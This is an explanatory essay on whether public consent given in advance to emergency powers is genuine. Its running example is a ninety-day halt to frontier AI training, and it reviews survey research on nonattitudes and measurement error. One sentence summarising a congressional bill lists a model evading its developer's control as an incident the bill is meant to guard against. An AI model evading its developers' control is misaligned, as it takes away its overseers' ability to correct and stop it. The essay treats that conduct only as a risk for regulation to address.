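# Public attention to hypothetical scenarios and the quality of advance consent

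## What advance consent is and when it is only nominal

Advance consent is agreement that people give now to a measure that the authorities will take only if a stated event happens later. The measure is part of a contingency plan, a rule or programme that states what the authorities may do if the event happens. Governments make such plans for epidemics and floods, and legislators now propose them for artificial intelligence. For example, a plan might allow the government to order a ninety-day halt to frontier training (the training of the most capable AI models) if an AI system passes a stated danger threshold.

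The US Congress is considering a closely related rule. Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026, and it grew out of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sets out the danger threshold as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to at least fifty deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend the model's development or use after finding that such a risk is present or impending. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only on a fresh finding.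 The bill applies to one developer's models at a time, so a general halt to frontier training would go much further. A second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down, suspend or slow advanced models, according to *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026) from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

One reason to settle this early comes from LawAI, a legal think tank, which complained that the government recently had to improvise a response using powers not designed for frontier AI, without due process for the company affected. Neither bill is law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive while President Trump opposed regulation. Kill-switch bills are still waiting as members prepare for the Congress that convenes in January 2027.

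A power that exists before an emergency can be said to have public backing only if the public actually agreed to it, and most people have given the scenario little thought. Their consent on paper or in a poll is meaningful if they understand what they are agreeing to and have reached a settled judgement about it, and nominal otherwise.

### Four ways a public can agree

Polls are the easiest way to seek advance consent. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI. Those respondents agreed to an aim, but they could still oppose the ninety-day halt or never have pictured a halt at all. A poll majority also binds nobody, although politicians cite it as if it were a mandate.

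In a referendum, voters decide on an actual text, and the result usually has legal force. Swiss voters voted this way on epidemic powers in 2013. Each voter casts a single yes or no vote on the whole law, including any clauses they have not read.

Representatives, not citizens, vote on a statute, and they can settle the rule in far more detail than any ballot paper could. In the version of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the emergency powers alone take up more than a dozen pages.

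A deliberative mini-public is a group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who study and discuss an issue before giving a judgement. Its members may understand the halt better than any other group of laypeople, but nobody outside this small group has agreed to anything. Treating their verdict as the public's means claiming that other people *would* have agreed after the same study, which political philosophers call hypothetical consent. Doctors make a similar claim when they presume that an unconscious patient would have said yes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* entry records that some bioethicists dismiss presumed consent as a fiction.

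### What makes consent count

Medical ethics has a detailed theory of when consent is morally meaningful. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, distinguished two things that doctors and courts both call informed consent. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a patient who substantially understands a procedure, and is not controlled by others, intentionally permits a professional to carry it out. The second is any consent that satisfies the institution's rules. Either can occur without the other. Under a North Carolina statute, a signed form was valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient had not. Conversely, Faden and Beauchamp imagine a nineteen-year-old who has considered for years whether to give her twin a kidney and agrees after long discussion. She has autonomously authorised the operation,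 but her consent has no legal effect in a state that sets the age for consenting to surgery at twenty-one.

Nominal consent in politics is like signing a form without reading it, or merely acquiescing. In Faden and Beauchamp's example, a child who submits to a principal's spanking has not given permission for it. Authorising something means giving another person the right to act and accepting some responsibility for what follows. Someone who tells an interviewer that a ninety-day halt "sounds fine" has probably done neither.

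Informed consent applies to politics only in a limited way. Faden and Beauchamp confined their concept to treatment and research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody thinks a change in traffic regulations needs each citizen's consent, even if it greatly alters accident rates. A training halt resembles the traffic rule, since it applies to its opponents as well as its supporters. The conditions of informed consent therefore cannot settle whether a government may order a halt, but they can settle whether a minister who says "the public has agreed to this" is telling the truth.

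Faden and Beauchamp treat competence as the ability to perform a particular task, which varies with the task and the moment. A patient may be able to weigh a simple, low-risk procedure but not a complicated, dangerous one. So members of the public would need to be not only old enough to vote but also able to compare a loss they can roughly picture (three months without new frontier models) with a danger that has no precedent. There is a case for asking early, because Faden and Beauchamp allow that a person may be more competent to consent now than later, and a calm public may judge a halt better than a frightened one.

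Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, warn that consent becomes impossible if it requires "complete understanding" and worthless if a signed form is enough. Their middle course is to require material information, the facts that a reasonable person needs in order to choose among the alternatives. For the halt, these would include who decides that a system has passed the threshold, what losses ninety days would cause and for whom, whether laboratories abroad would carry on training, and how the halt ends. People would not need to know how a neural network works. *Governance quality indicators for organ procurement policies* applies a similar standard to entire countries. It gives its top grade, "informed support", only where most people both know their country's rule on organ donation and agree with it.

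Some of the material facts do not exist yet because the event has not occurred, but this does not necessarily rule out informed consent. Bioethicists generally accept that a volunteer can give informed consent to an early drug trial whose side effects nobody knows, and some philosophers think consent is valid as long as people realise how little they understand. *Advance research directives*, an article on patients' advance consent to future research, sets out a more radical option, which is to stop requiring understanding for valid consent and treat consent as a declaration that changes what other people may do. On that account, a referendum would authorise the halt however little the voters understood. That may be true legally, but a government still could not tell from the result whether the voters had judged the matter.

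Nobody threatens a survey respondent, but consent can still fail to be voluntary because of what Beauchamp and Faden call influences that engineer the outcome. Examples include a one-sided campaign, or a question that offers only a halt or a catastrophe when other options exist. A false account of the alternatives spoils consent, but a grim scenario by itself does not. A patient whose only alternative to an unpleasant drug is death can still agree to take the drug.

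Specificity is how closely the consent fits the measure. Bioethicists distrust *carte blanche* consent, in which a patient lets the doctor do whatever seems appropriate, but ordinary people do not want to approve every detail either. In a national survey about donating tissue to research biobanks, *Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent* found that 44 percent rejected blanket consent and 43 percent rejected a fresh consent for every use. Fewer people, between 28 and 35 percent, rejected blanket consent when it came with a caution, limits or a right to withdraw. The ninety-day rule has the same intermediate form, a broad power with a trigger and an expiry date. But "a stated danger threshold" is specific only if somebody has stated it and the public knows what it is. Precision also makes consent harder to understand, because each added safeguard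 is one more thing to take in, and long consent forms are known to be hard to follow.

### Four tests

These conditions describe an ideal, and nobody can look inside a population to see whether it has met them. Four observable tests come close.

Competence and information both depend on whether people attended to the scenario, because nobody can understand a rule for a case they have never considered. The pollster Daniel Yankelovich used "raw opinion" for the views of people who give a subject ten minutes. A serious objection to requiring attention is that a fair opportunity to choose may be enough. Some philosophers hold that if a doctor explains a treatment clearly and the patient does not bother to listen, the consent is still good. Citizens who ignore the official booklet before a referendum have had the same opportunity. This is a reasonable defence of the result's legitimacy, but it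 does not show that those citizens formed a judgement.

A settled judgement should stay the same when people are asked again and when they are reminded of the costs. Yankelovich (2004), in *Yankelovich Offers Perspectives On 14 Years Of Practice*, recalled averaging some seventeen polls on President Clinton's health care plan and finding 71 percent in favour. Support fell to 34 percent as interviewers pressed people on costs and inconveniences. A pollster who presses only the costs can lower support for almost anything, so the size of that fall is weaker evidence than Yankelovich took it to be. It does show that the same headline figure can reflect very different degrees of conviction. Stability is not enough, though, because dogmatic answers are also very stable, and Yankelovich worried that people who hear only their own side grow more dogmatic. Druckman (2013), in *Pathologies of Studying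 Public Opinion, Political Communication, and Democratic Responsiveness*, likewise found problems in the way scholars often define "quality opinion".

One test of advance consent is whether people's answers predict what they later do and accept. People who authorise a measure accept some responsibility for it, so they should be readier to bear its burdens. In an epidemic, researchers can observe whether people stay at home. A training halt would require almost nothing of most citizens directly, so researchers would have to look at whether people put up with delayed products and falling share prices or turn on the government that ordered the halt.

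Another test is whether people still endorse the choice when the event comes. A patient can withdraw consent up to the last moment, and a doctor who goes ahead regardless does wrong, whereas a voter cannot take back a vote. But medicine also recognises advance directives, which people use to deliberately bind their later selves. If the public approved the halt in a quiet year and rejected it on the day, either the earlier consent was only nominal or fear and lost income had overridden a sound judgement. Telling these apart requires results from the other tests. The expiry date helps a little because it forces a review after ninety days, though under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce would conduct that review, not the public.

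Researchers can run the tests of attention and stability today. The other two require an emergency, and until an AI emergency happens, researchers have to rely on evidence from past disasters and epidemics.

Deciding what share of the public has to pass raises a problem that Faden and Beauchamp faced with hospital rules. They concluded that no percentage, whether 60 or 100, could be shown to be the right one, and compared procedures instead. Other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it yields more genuine authorisations, lets fewer hollow ones through and turns fewer genuine ones away. Opinion polls are bad at screening out hollow consent. A mini-public does this well, but its verdict, however carefully considered, doesn't authorise anything if it is only advisory.

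### Where the four views divide

Sceptics about public opinion hold that most answers about hypothetical emergencies are nonattitudes, given by people who had no opinion until somebody asked. If so, a majority for the ninety-day halt would mainly reflect the wording of the question and the mood of the week. These sceptics treat attention as decisive and unstable answers as a sign that it was missing.

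Other researchers reply that people do have real preferences, for example about safety or how far to trust the government, but that a single survey question measures them crudely. If so, combining the answers to several related questions should remove much of the apparent wavering. These researchers base their case on how stable preferences are once measurement error is removed, but their view also implies that the combined answers should predict behaviour better than any single answer.

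Advocates of deliberation can accept nearly everything the sceptics say about raw opinion, but they deny that it is fixed. They argue that ordinary people will reach a judgement that deserves weight if they have time, balanced evidence and each other's arguments. Their test is again attention, but they apply it to the citizens who took part in the deliberation, not to the whole population.

Defenders of electoral delegation, which leaves a decision to elected representatives whom voters can later remove, think all this asks too much of the public. They argue that voters authorise people rather than plans, so a citizen who has never heard of a danger threshold can still elect a legislator to deal with it. They care about whether voters endorse the decision afterwards, which they judge by the next election.

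## The case that most opinions on hypothetical issues are made up on the spot

When interviewers ask people the same question a second time, many give a different answer, even if nothing relevant has happened in between. Political scientists call this response instability, and sceptics about public opinion take it as a sign that many of the answers were nonattitudes, meaning answers from people who had no real opinion on the question.

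### The black-and-white model

The political scientist Philip Converse made the classic version of this argument in 1964, using a survey of the same Americans interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The questions concerned live controversies, such as school desegregation, foreign aid, and whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side two years apart, compared with the ten expected if everyone had tossed a coin. The correlations between one interview and the next were mostly between about 0.3 and 0.5, where 1 means that the earlier answer fully predicts the later one and 0 means that it doesn't help predict it. Party loyalty was far more stable.

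People do change their minds for good reasons, but Converse had evidence that this was not the main cause of their changing answers. Answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart, whereas they should have agreed less if opinions had been drifting. The only plausible pattern Converse could find to fit this was a "black and white" one, in which some people hold fixed views and everybody else answers at random.

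To apply the model to the ninety-day halt to AI training, suppose that 20 people in every 100 hold fixed views, 16 in favour of the halt and 4 against, and that the other 80 answer by tossing a coin.

| Out of 100 people | Fixed views | Coin-tossers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the halt in the first interview | 16 | 40 | 56 |
| Give the same answer in two interviews | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Give the same answer in three interviews | 20 | 20 | 40 |

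Suppose that 20 of 100 respondents have fixed opinions on a hypothetical issue, 16 in favor and 4 against, and the other 80 toss a coin each time they are asked. On average, a poll would find 56 percent support, but 40 of those 56 supporters would have answered at random. Sixty people would give the same answer in two interviews, which could make the public seem fairly thoughtful. The correlation between the two sets of answers would be just under 0.19, or 0.2 if the fixed opinions were evenly divided, and it would be the same whether the interviews were six weeks or six years apart. A third interview would not identify the people with real opinions, because 40 people would give the same answer all three times, half of them by chance.

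Converse tested the model on the question about housing and electric power. Under the model, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was answering at random, so the switchers' 1958 and 1960 answers should be uncorrelated. Those who did not switch are a mixture, in known proportions, of people with fixed opinions and people whose random answers happened to match, and the model predicted a correlation of 0.47 for this group. The actual correlations were 0.004 for the switchers and 0.49 for the rest.

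That is an extremely good fit, but Converse had picked the question as the most likely to fit, because it was abstract and little had happened in those years to change anyone's mind about it. The other issues fitted less well, and Converse had to assume that a small additional group had really changed sides. The evidence for purely random answers therefore comes from one favourable case, and it would be rash to apply the 80 percent in the table to every issue.

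One objection is that badly written questions caused the instability. Converse replied by looking at people who had raised a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the same questions were much more stable, which suggests that the wording was clear enough for people who already cared about the subject. Later critics still attributed most of the instability to measurement error.

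### Answering from whatever comes to mind

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) shared Converse's doubt that people have ready-made opinions, but they offered a more believable account of how people answer than coin-tossing, which doesn't fit someone who gives reasons. They argue that most people hold considerations, meaning reasons for favouring one side, on both sides of most issues. A question brings some of these to mind, partly by chance, though those the person has thought about recently are more likely to come up. The person then averages them and picks the nearest option. Someone who rarely thinks about the subject may have only one consideration to go on.

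For example, a respondent might believe both that AI companies are reckless and that governments abuse emergency powers. Asked about the halt just after news of an AI accident, this person says yes. Asked again a month later, after a scandal about government surveillance, the same person says no. Each answer is sincere and draws on a real belief, but the respondent has never weighed the two beliefs against each other.

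The theory also explains why attention should make answers steadier. Suppose four-fifths of the considerations in a person's head favour the halt. If only one comes to mind in each interview, the person says yes 80 percent of the time, and the answers from two interviews match 68 percent of the time. If three come to mind and the majority decides, the answers match about 81 percent of the time, even though the person's mix of beliefs is the same.

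Zaller and Feldman tested the theory with a 1987 pilot survey for the American National Election Studies. Interviewers questioned 457 people by telephone in May, and 360 of them again in June, about government job guarantees, aid to black Americans, and the level of public services. Half the sample answered each question and then described what had gone through their minds. The other half talked about the main ideas in the question before answering it. Coders then recorded which side each remark favoured.

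*Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1987), an earlier report on the pilot, found that about 40 percent of the people who talked first made opposing remarks on an issue within one interview, and about two-thirds did so across both. In May, one teacher emphatically wanted more public spending because of a crisis in education. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention education.

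People whose remarks all pointed the same way also gave steadier answers. Among those who explained themselves after answering the question on job guarantees, 91 percent of people with consistent remarks took the same side in both months, compared with half of those whose remarks were evenly divided. The evenly divided group had only seven people, but Zaller and Feldman found a statistically significant link in five of six such comparisons.

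They found that how consistent a person's remarks were within a single interview barely predicted whether the answer would change, which is their most troubling result for anyone seeking advance consent. The teacher sounded completely convinced both times. An interviewer who hears a respondent argue firmly for the halt therefore can't tell whether that conviction will last the month.

The pilot has weaknesses. Coders disagreed on 10 to 15 percent of cases, and people asked to explain an answer they have just given may invent reasons to match it. The correlation between remarks and answers was about 0.7 when people made the remarks after answering and about 0.4 when they made them before. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of that gap to coding errors, but invented justifications would also produce one.

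Experiments on question order are stronger evidence because researchers change what comes to mind and measure the effect on people's answers. In a well-known Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman cite, 37 percent of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73 percent of those first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. Another team found that earlier questions shifted the answers of people with mixed feelings by an average of 19 percentage points, even though these people said the issue was very important to them.

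This theory is more favourable to the public than Converse's, because it allows that people's answers reflect real beliefs. The answers still do not amount to consent, because a person who has never weighed distrust of AI companies against distrust of government has not reached a settled judgement.

### Opinions about laws that do not exist

The most direct way to catch people making up opinions is to ask them about an issue that doesn't exist. George Bishop's group at the University of Cincinnati invented a Public Affairs Act and found that about a third of respondents took a position on it. The share fell to around one in ten when interviewers first offered an explicit chance to say "no opinion". *Opinions on Fictitious Issues* (Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick, 1986) reports a later experiment in which different groups were asked different versions of questions about three fictitious issues.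 It concludes that much of the effect comes from the pressure to answer, which depends on how interviewers ask the question and how they handle a "don't know".

In *Fictitious issues revisited*, Sturgis and Smith (2010) asked people in Britain about bills that did not exist. In August 2006, interviewers visited people in 210 constituencies and asked each about either a Monetary Control Bill or an Agricultural Trade Bill. Respondents could choose from five answers, from strong support to strong opposition, with a neutral option in the middle. Fifteen percent took a side on the monetary bill and 11 percent on the agricultural one. Between a fifth and a quarter chose the neutral option, many of them probably to avoid admitting that they had never heard of the bill.

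These answers were not random. Supporters of the monetary bill outnumbered opponents by two to one. Labour voters were more favourable to the agricultural bill than other voters were, perhaps because they took it to be about aid and debt relief for poor countries, which was in the news. Sturgis and Smith conclude that people guess what an unfamiliar proposal means and then judge that guess by their existing loyalties. But a person who approves an imagined bill has not approved the real one. For example, someone who hears "halt to frontier training" and pictures the government switching off chatbots has not agreed to the ninety-day rule.

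People who described themselves as interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on a fictitious bill. On the agricultural bill, each step up in stated interest raised the odds of giving an opinion by about 150 percent. The effect was larger when the interest question came first, presumably because people who have just claimed an interest feel that they ought to have a view. People who knew more about politics were less likely to give an opinion, though this effect was weaker. Screening a poll for people who say they follow politics could therefore increase the share of made-up opinions.

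People without an opinion on an issue can take one from a party label. *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*, Jones's article in the Spectator, describes a British survey in which the polling company YouGov reused the fictitious Public Affairs Act. Overall, 18 percent offered an opinion on repealing the Act, and they were evenly divided. Labour voters were also divided, by 12 percent to 11. When YouGov told them that some Conservative politicians wanted repeal, they opposed it by 24 percent to 10. When it told them that Labour politicians wanted repeal, they supported it by 19 percent to 4. The party subgroups were small, so the exact figures are unreliable, but supporters of both parties showed the same pattern.

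Sceptics tend to overstate what these experiments prove. In all of them most people declined to take a side, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that 80 percent of the public will make up an answer to anything. An AI emergency may lead more people to make up an opinion than an obscure bill does, because AI is familiar and the scenario is easy to picture, so respondents are less likely to notice that they have no opinion on it. This is a guess, and the experiments do not settle it.

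A small share of made-up answers can still decide a poll if those answers lean one way. Suppose that, in the earlier example, 80 percent of the fixed group oppose the halt, while 60 percent of the other 80 people say yes because a halt sounds prudent. The poll would then show 52 percent in favour, although most people with a real opinion are against.

In *The Consequences of Measuring Non-Attitudes about Foreign Trade Preferences*, Cobb and Nance (2011) asked 663 adults in North Carolina about free trade agreements shortly before the 2010 elections. The state had lost some 380,000 manufacturing jobs since the North American agreement took effect, yet 51 percent of respondents said they rarely or never thought about trade. The same share gave a neutral answer at first, and opponents slightly outnumbered supporters among the rest. When Cobb and Nance pressed the neutral respondents to choose,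 a majority in favour of trade agreements appeared. Among people who thought about trade often, opponents led by about two to one.

Some people may think often about trade because they lost a job to it, so others might not reach the same view after reflection. But a politician who cited the final majority would have relied on the people who cared least.

### How many people hold stable views

Converse's data are more than sixty years old. In *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, Freeder, Lenz and Turney produced a newer estimate by reanalysing American and British surveys that interviewed the same people more than once. They combined several questions into one score to reduce measurement error, then grouped people by whether they knew where the parties or candidates stood. To count as knowing, a respondent had to place the left-wing party or candidate to the left of the right-wing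 one in both interviews.

People who knew where the candidates stood had much more stable opinions. In the American survey of 1972 to 1976, the correlation between people's scores four years apart was 0.88 for those who placed the candidates correctly on all four economic issues and 0.36 for those who got all four wrong. Adding questions to the score barely raised the correlation for people without this knowledge, which is hard to explain if they hold firm views that single questions measure badly.

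Freeder and colleagues first found that about 25 to 50 percent of Americans, depending on the survey, belonged to groups whose correlation was at least 0.7. But even among people who knew the party positions, those who disagreed with their own party on an issue usually had unstable views on it. Only 70 to 80 percent agreed with their party. Freeder and colleagues then excluded the rest, which gave their headline estimate that about 20 to 40 percent of Americans have stable views on a given issue.

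The result depends on the threshold chosen. A correlation describes a group, and a group with a correlation below 0.7 still contains some people with firm opinions. The British figures were also higher, at 40 to 60 percent, before the adjustment for party agreement. On the other hand, many of the people counted as stable may simply have learned their party's position and repeated it, rather than forming a judgement of their own.

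In *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan divided the variation in people's answers into three parts. They used a survey that asked 1,137 Americans about specific policies in January 2014 and reached 513 of them again about six weeks later. On average, a general left-right outlook explained about one-seventh of the variation, and stable views peculiar to the person and the issue explained three-sevenths. The remaining three-sevenths was instability. Its share was higher among people who knew little about politics (51 percent) than among those who knew more (38 percent).

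The three-sevenths figure is a share of the variation, not of the people. The unstable share includes measurement error as well as made-up answers, and the survey cannot separate them. More than half of the variation is still stable preference, which suggests that the worked example's figure of 20 percent with fixed views is too low for prominent issues. Opinions on immigration and marijuana were fairly steady, while those on trade unions were the least stable.

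### Why future contingencies should be worse

Lauderdale and colleagues studied high-profile issues and expected opinions on less prominent ones to be less stable. Questions about a measure that depends on a future event have nearly every feature associated with unstable answers. Converse found that stability declined as questions moved from jobs to foreign policy, and an AI emergency that has not happened is even further from daily life. Zaller and Feldman's theory also implies unstable answers, because people who have had no reason to think about a halt will have few considerations to draw on and will rely heavily on whatever the interviewer or the news has just mentioned.

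Freeder and colleagues also find that stable views mostly belong to people who know their party's position and share it, but the parties may not have taken a position on a new contingency. American legislators of both parties sponsor the FRONTIER Act, so a voter looking for a party line on emergency powers over AI would not find a clear one.

This could change quickly. In 1960 almost the whole electorate learned that John F. Kennedy was a Catholic, and this affected the votes of even the least politically sophisticated Protestants and Catholics. If one party campaigned for a halt and the other denounced it, people's answers about the halt would probably become much steadier within months. The answers would be no better informed, and a sceptic would say that voters had learned which side to take but not what the rule does.

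Freeder and colleagues found that on a few issues, such as abortion, people had moderately stable views even without knowing the parties' positions. Whether to halt a dangerous machine might be another such issue, but who decides that a system has passed the threshold, and whether ninety days is long enough, surely are not. The sceptical argument is therefore more convincing about the details of a contingency plan than about its general aim.

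This argument extends findings about current issues to future ones. Converse, Zaller and Feldman, Freeder and colleagues, and Lauderdale and colleagues all asked about policies already in dispute, and none of them compared a present policy with one that would apply only after a stated event. Researchers could test the difference cheaply by asking the same people twice, six weeks apart, about the ninety-day halt and about a familiar policy described in equal detail. Sceptics should expect noticeably more people to change their answers about the halt, especially among those who cannot say where the parties stand. If answers about the halt proved as steady as those about immigration, that would seriously weaken the claim that people are more likely to make up opinions on hypothetical issues.

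## The case that people hold real preferences which surveys measure badly

Some political scientists accept that people often change their answers but deny that this shows a lack of opinions. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, explains their reasoning with a bathroom scale that is randomly off by twenty or thirty pounds. Someone who steps on it twice sees two different weights even though their weight has not changed. If a survey question works like that scale, a poll on the ninety-day halt could be very noisy and still record something the public really thinks.

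### Achen's correction

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed Converse's own interviews from 1956 to 1960 and attributed nearly all the inconsistency to vague questions. The method treats each answer as a true opinion plus a random error. A question's reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences in true opinion. True stability is the correlation between people's true opinions at two different times. Random errors add to the spread of the answers but do nothing to link one interview with the next, so they shrink the correlation that researchers see:

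observed correlation = reliability × true stability

Suppose people's answers about the halt correlate at 0.36 across two interviews. If the question has a reliability of 0.4, true stability is 0.36 divided by 0.4, or 0.9, and hardly anyone has really changed their mind.

A correlation of 0.36 between two interviews could come from a reliability of 0.4 and a true stability of 0.9, or from a reliability of 0.9 and a true stability of 0.4. A third interview helps separate these explanations because real changes of mind accumulate over time and random errors do not. In a simple version of the method, which the sociologist David Heise published in 1969, reliability equals the correlation between the first and second interviews, times the correlation between the second and third, divided by the correlation between the first and third. If those correlations are 0.36, 0.36 and 0.324, reliability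 is 0.4. If all three are 0.36, reliability is 0.36 and true stability is perfect. Converse's data looked much like the second case, because agreement between interviews did not decline with time.

The correction assumes that errors in one interview are unrelated to errors in the next and to the person's true opinion, and that the question is equally reliable each time. Achen knew that this was not quite true. When someone strongly agrees, an interviewer can err only by recording less agreement, so errors at the ends of the scale all point towards the middle. Merging the five answer options into three should have made this problem worse, but the results barely changed.

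A more serious problem is that the correction counts all randomness as error, whatever its cause. In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 people toss a coin each time. The correlation between any two interviews is just under 0.19, so the formula gives a reliability of 0.19 and a true stability of 1. Stability comes out as perfect even though four-fifths of people have no opinion, because the formula treats each coin-tosser as having a permanent true opinion exactly halfway between yes and no.

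Achen therefore needed separate evidence that the questions were at fault. Vague questions should confuse everybody, whereas missing opinions should be more common among people who know and care little about politics. Achen found that the amount of error barely varied with political knowledge or interest. But according to Zaller, later researchers with richer data have usually found that political knowledge explains some of the randomness. In *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, Alwin and Krosnick (1991) estimated the reliability of 96 attitude questions from five American panels and found that people with less schooling gave less reliable answers. Reliability also depended on how the questions were designed, so both sides were partly right.

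As Freeder and colleagues note, Converse's defenders also point out that politicians and other elites give much steadier answers than the public to identical questions. If vague questions made the public's answers unsteady, they ought to do the same to politicians' answers. The original American comparison was weaker, because Converse had to rewrite the questions for congressional candidates, who found the simplistic wording hard to answer.

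### Whether the switchers answered at random

John Pierce and Douglas Rose published a similar defence of the public in 1974. According to *Nonattitudes*, Smith's 1981 review of the dispute, they argued that people's attitudes are stable but their answers vary because of passing influences and crude questions. They re-examined Converse's findings and found that the spread of answers did not match what people would produce by flipping a fair coin. Converse replied that the coin could be biased, for instance towards agreeing. Achen, who sided with Pierce and Rose, also thought their unusual methods left some key results open to several interpretations.

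Robert Erikson ran a more telling test in 1979. If people who switched sides were answering at random, their answers should have had no connection with their other opinions. Erikson measured this connection with a statistic called gamma, which is 0 when two answers are unrelated and 1 when they go together perfectly. Gamma averaged 0.60 among people who kept to one side and 0.29 among those who switched, so the switchers' answers evidently reflected some real opinion.

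But Erikson's average covered issues on which Converse had already conceded that some people really changed their minds. Smith looked separately at the question about housing and electric power, which had fitted Converse's model almost perfectly. In 1956, answers to this question had an average association of 0.45 with answers to four other domestic questions among people who stayed on one side, but only 0.09 among people who switched. Random answering therefore still describes well how some people responded to that question, though it is a poor account of instability in general.

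### Averaging many questions

In 2008, Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder tried to remove measurement error instead of estimating it. They took answers from American election panels and averaged many questions on one broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy, so that errors on individual questions would tend to cancel out. The combined scores were far more stable than single answers, and with enough questions they were almost as stable as party loyalty. Differences between well-informed and badly informed people also shrank. These are the strongest results for the measurement view.

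Averaging answers to several questions makes a measure more reliable. If each question has a reliability of 0.4, the average of four equally good questions on the same subject has a reliability of 0.73, and the average of ten has 0.87. With a true stability of 0.9, the observed correlation would rise from 0.36 with one question to 0.65 with four and 0.78 with ten. Averaging real questions helps less, probably because no two of them measure quite the same thing. In the American panel of 1972 to 1976, Freeder and colleagues found that using four economic questions instead of one raised the average correlation from 0.43 to 0.61.

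They object that averaging reduces randomness from any source, including made-up answers. Averaging also changes what researchers are measuring. Suppose someone strongly supports the ninety-day halt and just as strongly opposes licences for AI companies. The two answers average out to a moderate position on AI regulation, which this person does not hold. Freeder and colleagues found that people who did not know the parties' positions often combined extreme views from both sides, and so looked moderate on the combined scale. A stable score on AI regulation would therefore be good evidence of a general leaning, but it could not show that people had a settled view of the halt.

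### Noise that better questions do not remove

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, reject both usual explanations. They asked people the same question twice within a few minutes, too soon for anything relevant to change, with similar questions in between. In most questions, people chose between two invented candidates described by lists of traits. In an earlier study by King and other colleagues that used this design, none of the 9,472 participants mentioned a repeated question. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23 percent of people changed their answer, compared with the 50 percent expected if they had answered at random.

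Jenke and King compared four questions from the American National Election Studies with versions that had improved wording, and none of the improvements significantly changed how unstable the answers were. They also tested Zaller and Feldman's idea that answers depend on what happens to be on a person's mind. If they are right, putting the same prompt before the question both times should have made answers steadier, but it had almost no effect. This is weaker evidence than the wording results, because one prompt may control only a little of what comes to mind.

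Attention affected how consistently people answered. Those who spent two seconds on a question changed their answers about half the time, as they would if they answered by coin toss. The rate fell to 22 percent among those who took about ten seconds and levelled off among those who took longer.

Jenke and King conclude that much of the remaining instability is a normal feature of human choice. In one experiment, they told people that Candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being the better choice and asked them to vote for four offices. Choosing A every time gives the best chance of being right on each vote, but 45 percent of people mixed their votes, as did an average of 50.5 percent across eight versions of the experiment. Jenke and King compare this with probability matching, a habit also seen in pigeons and bees, in which the chance of choosing an option equals the believed chance that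 it is right. Some people may have been deliberately hedging across the four offices rather than voting at random.

On this account, a person who is 70 percent confident that the halt is a good idea would say yes 70 percent of the time. They would give different answers in two interviews 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even if their confidence never changed. A changed answer would then be a sign of doubt rather than of having no opinion.

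The average of 23 percent is not enough to settle who is right. It would arise if everyone gave their preferred answer 87 percent of the time, but also if 46 percent of people chose between the two answers at random and everyone else never changed theirs. The experiments show that answers contain a lot of noise even when the questions are clear and the preferences are known. But because the researchers supplied those preferences, the experiments cannot show that people have preferences about a policy they have never considered.

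Answers to complicated questions were also the least stable. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, while 53 percent changed their answer to a long question about environmental regulation. However, that question had seven answer options, which made small shifts easy. A fair question about the halt would have to explain the danger threshold, who applies it, and how the ninety days can end or be renewed. If pollsters shortened it, people would be agreeing to something vaguer.

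### When errors cancel and when they do not

Governments need to know what the public wants as a whole, and individual errors may not matter for that, because mistaken yeses and mistaken noes can cancel out. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro made this argument in *The Rational Public* (1992). They collected over a thousand questions that American pollsters had asked repeatedly over half a century and found no significant change in collective opinion on more than half of them, even though individual answers could waver.

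Steady totals don't prove that people hold real opinions, since ten thousand coin tosses will also come up about half heads every time. The argument also assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction. If they aren't, it can fail even when every respondent has a real opinion. Suppose that 45 percent of the public truly favour the halt and 55 percent oppose it. The table compares a neutral question with one that opens by describing a catastrophe.

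| | Neutral question | Question that opens with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters who answer no | 13% | 5% |
| Opponents who answer yes | 13% | 24% |
| Poll result in favour of the halt | 46% | 56% |
| People who change their answer when asked again | 23% | 24% |

The poll gets the majority right with the neutral question but wrong with the slanted one, because the slanted wording leads far more opponents than supporters to give the wrong answer. A larger sample would only make the wrong result look more certain. Asking people again would not reveal the bias either, since almost the same share would change their answers as with the neutral question. Jenke and King make the same point about abortion. Putting the word "baby" into a question may greatly increase anti-abortion answers, but it should not affect instability if the word is there both times. Achen's correction also misses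 this kind of bias, because a correlation does not change when everyone shifts by the same amount.

### From a general value to a specific rule

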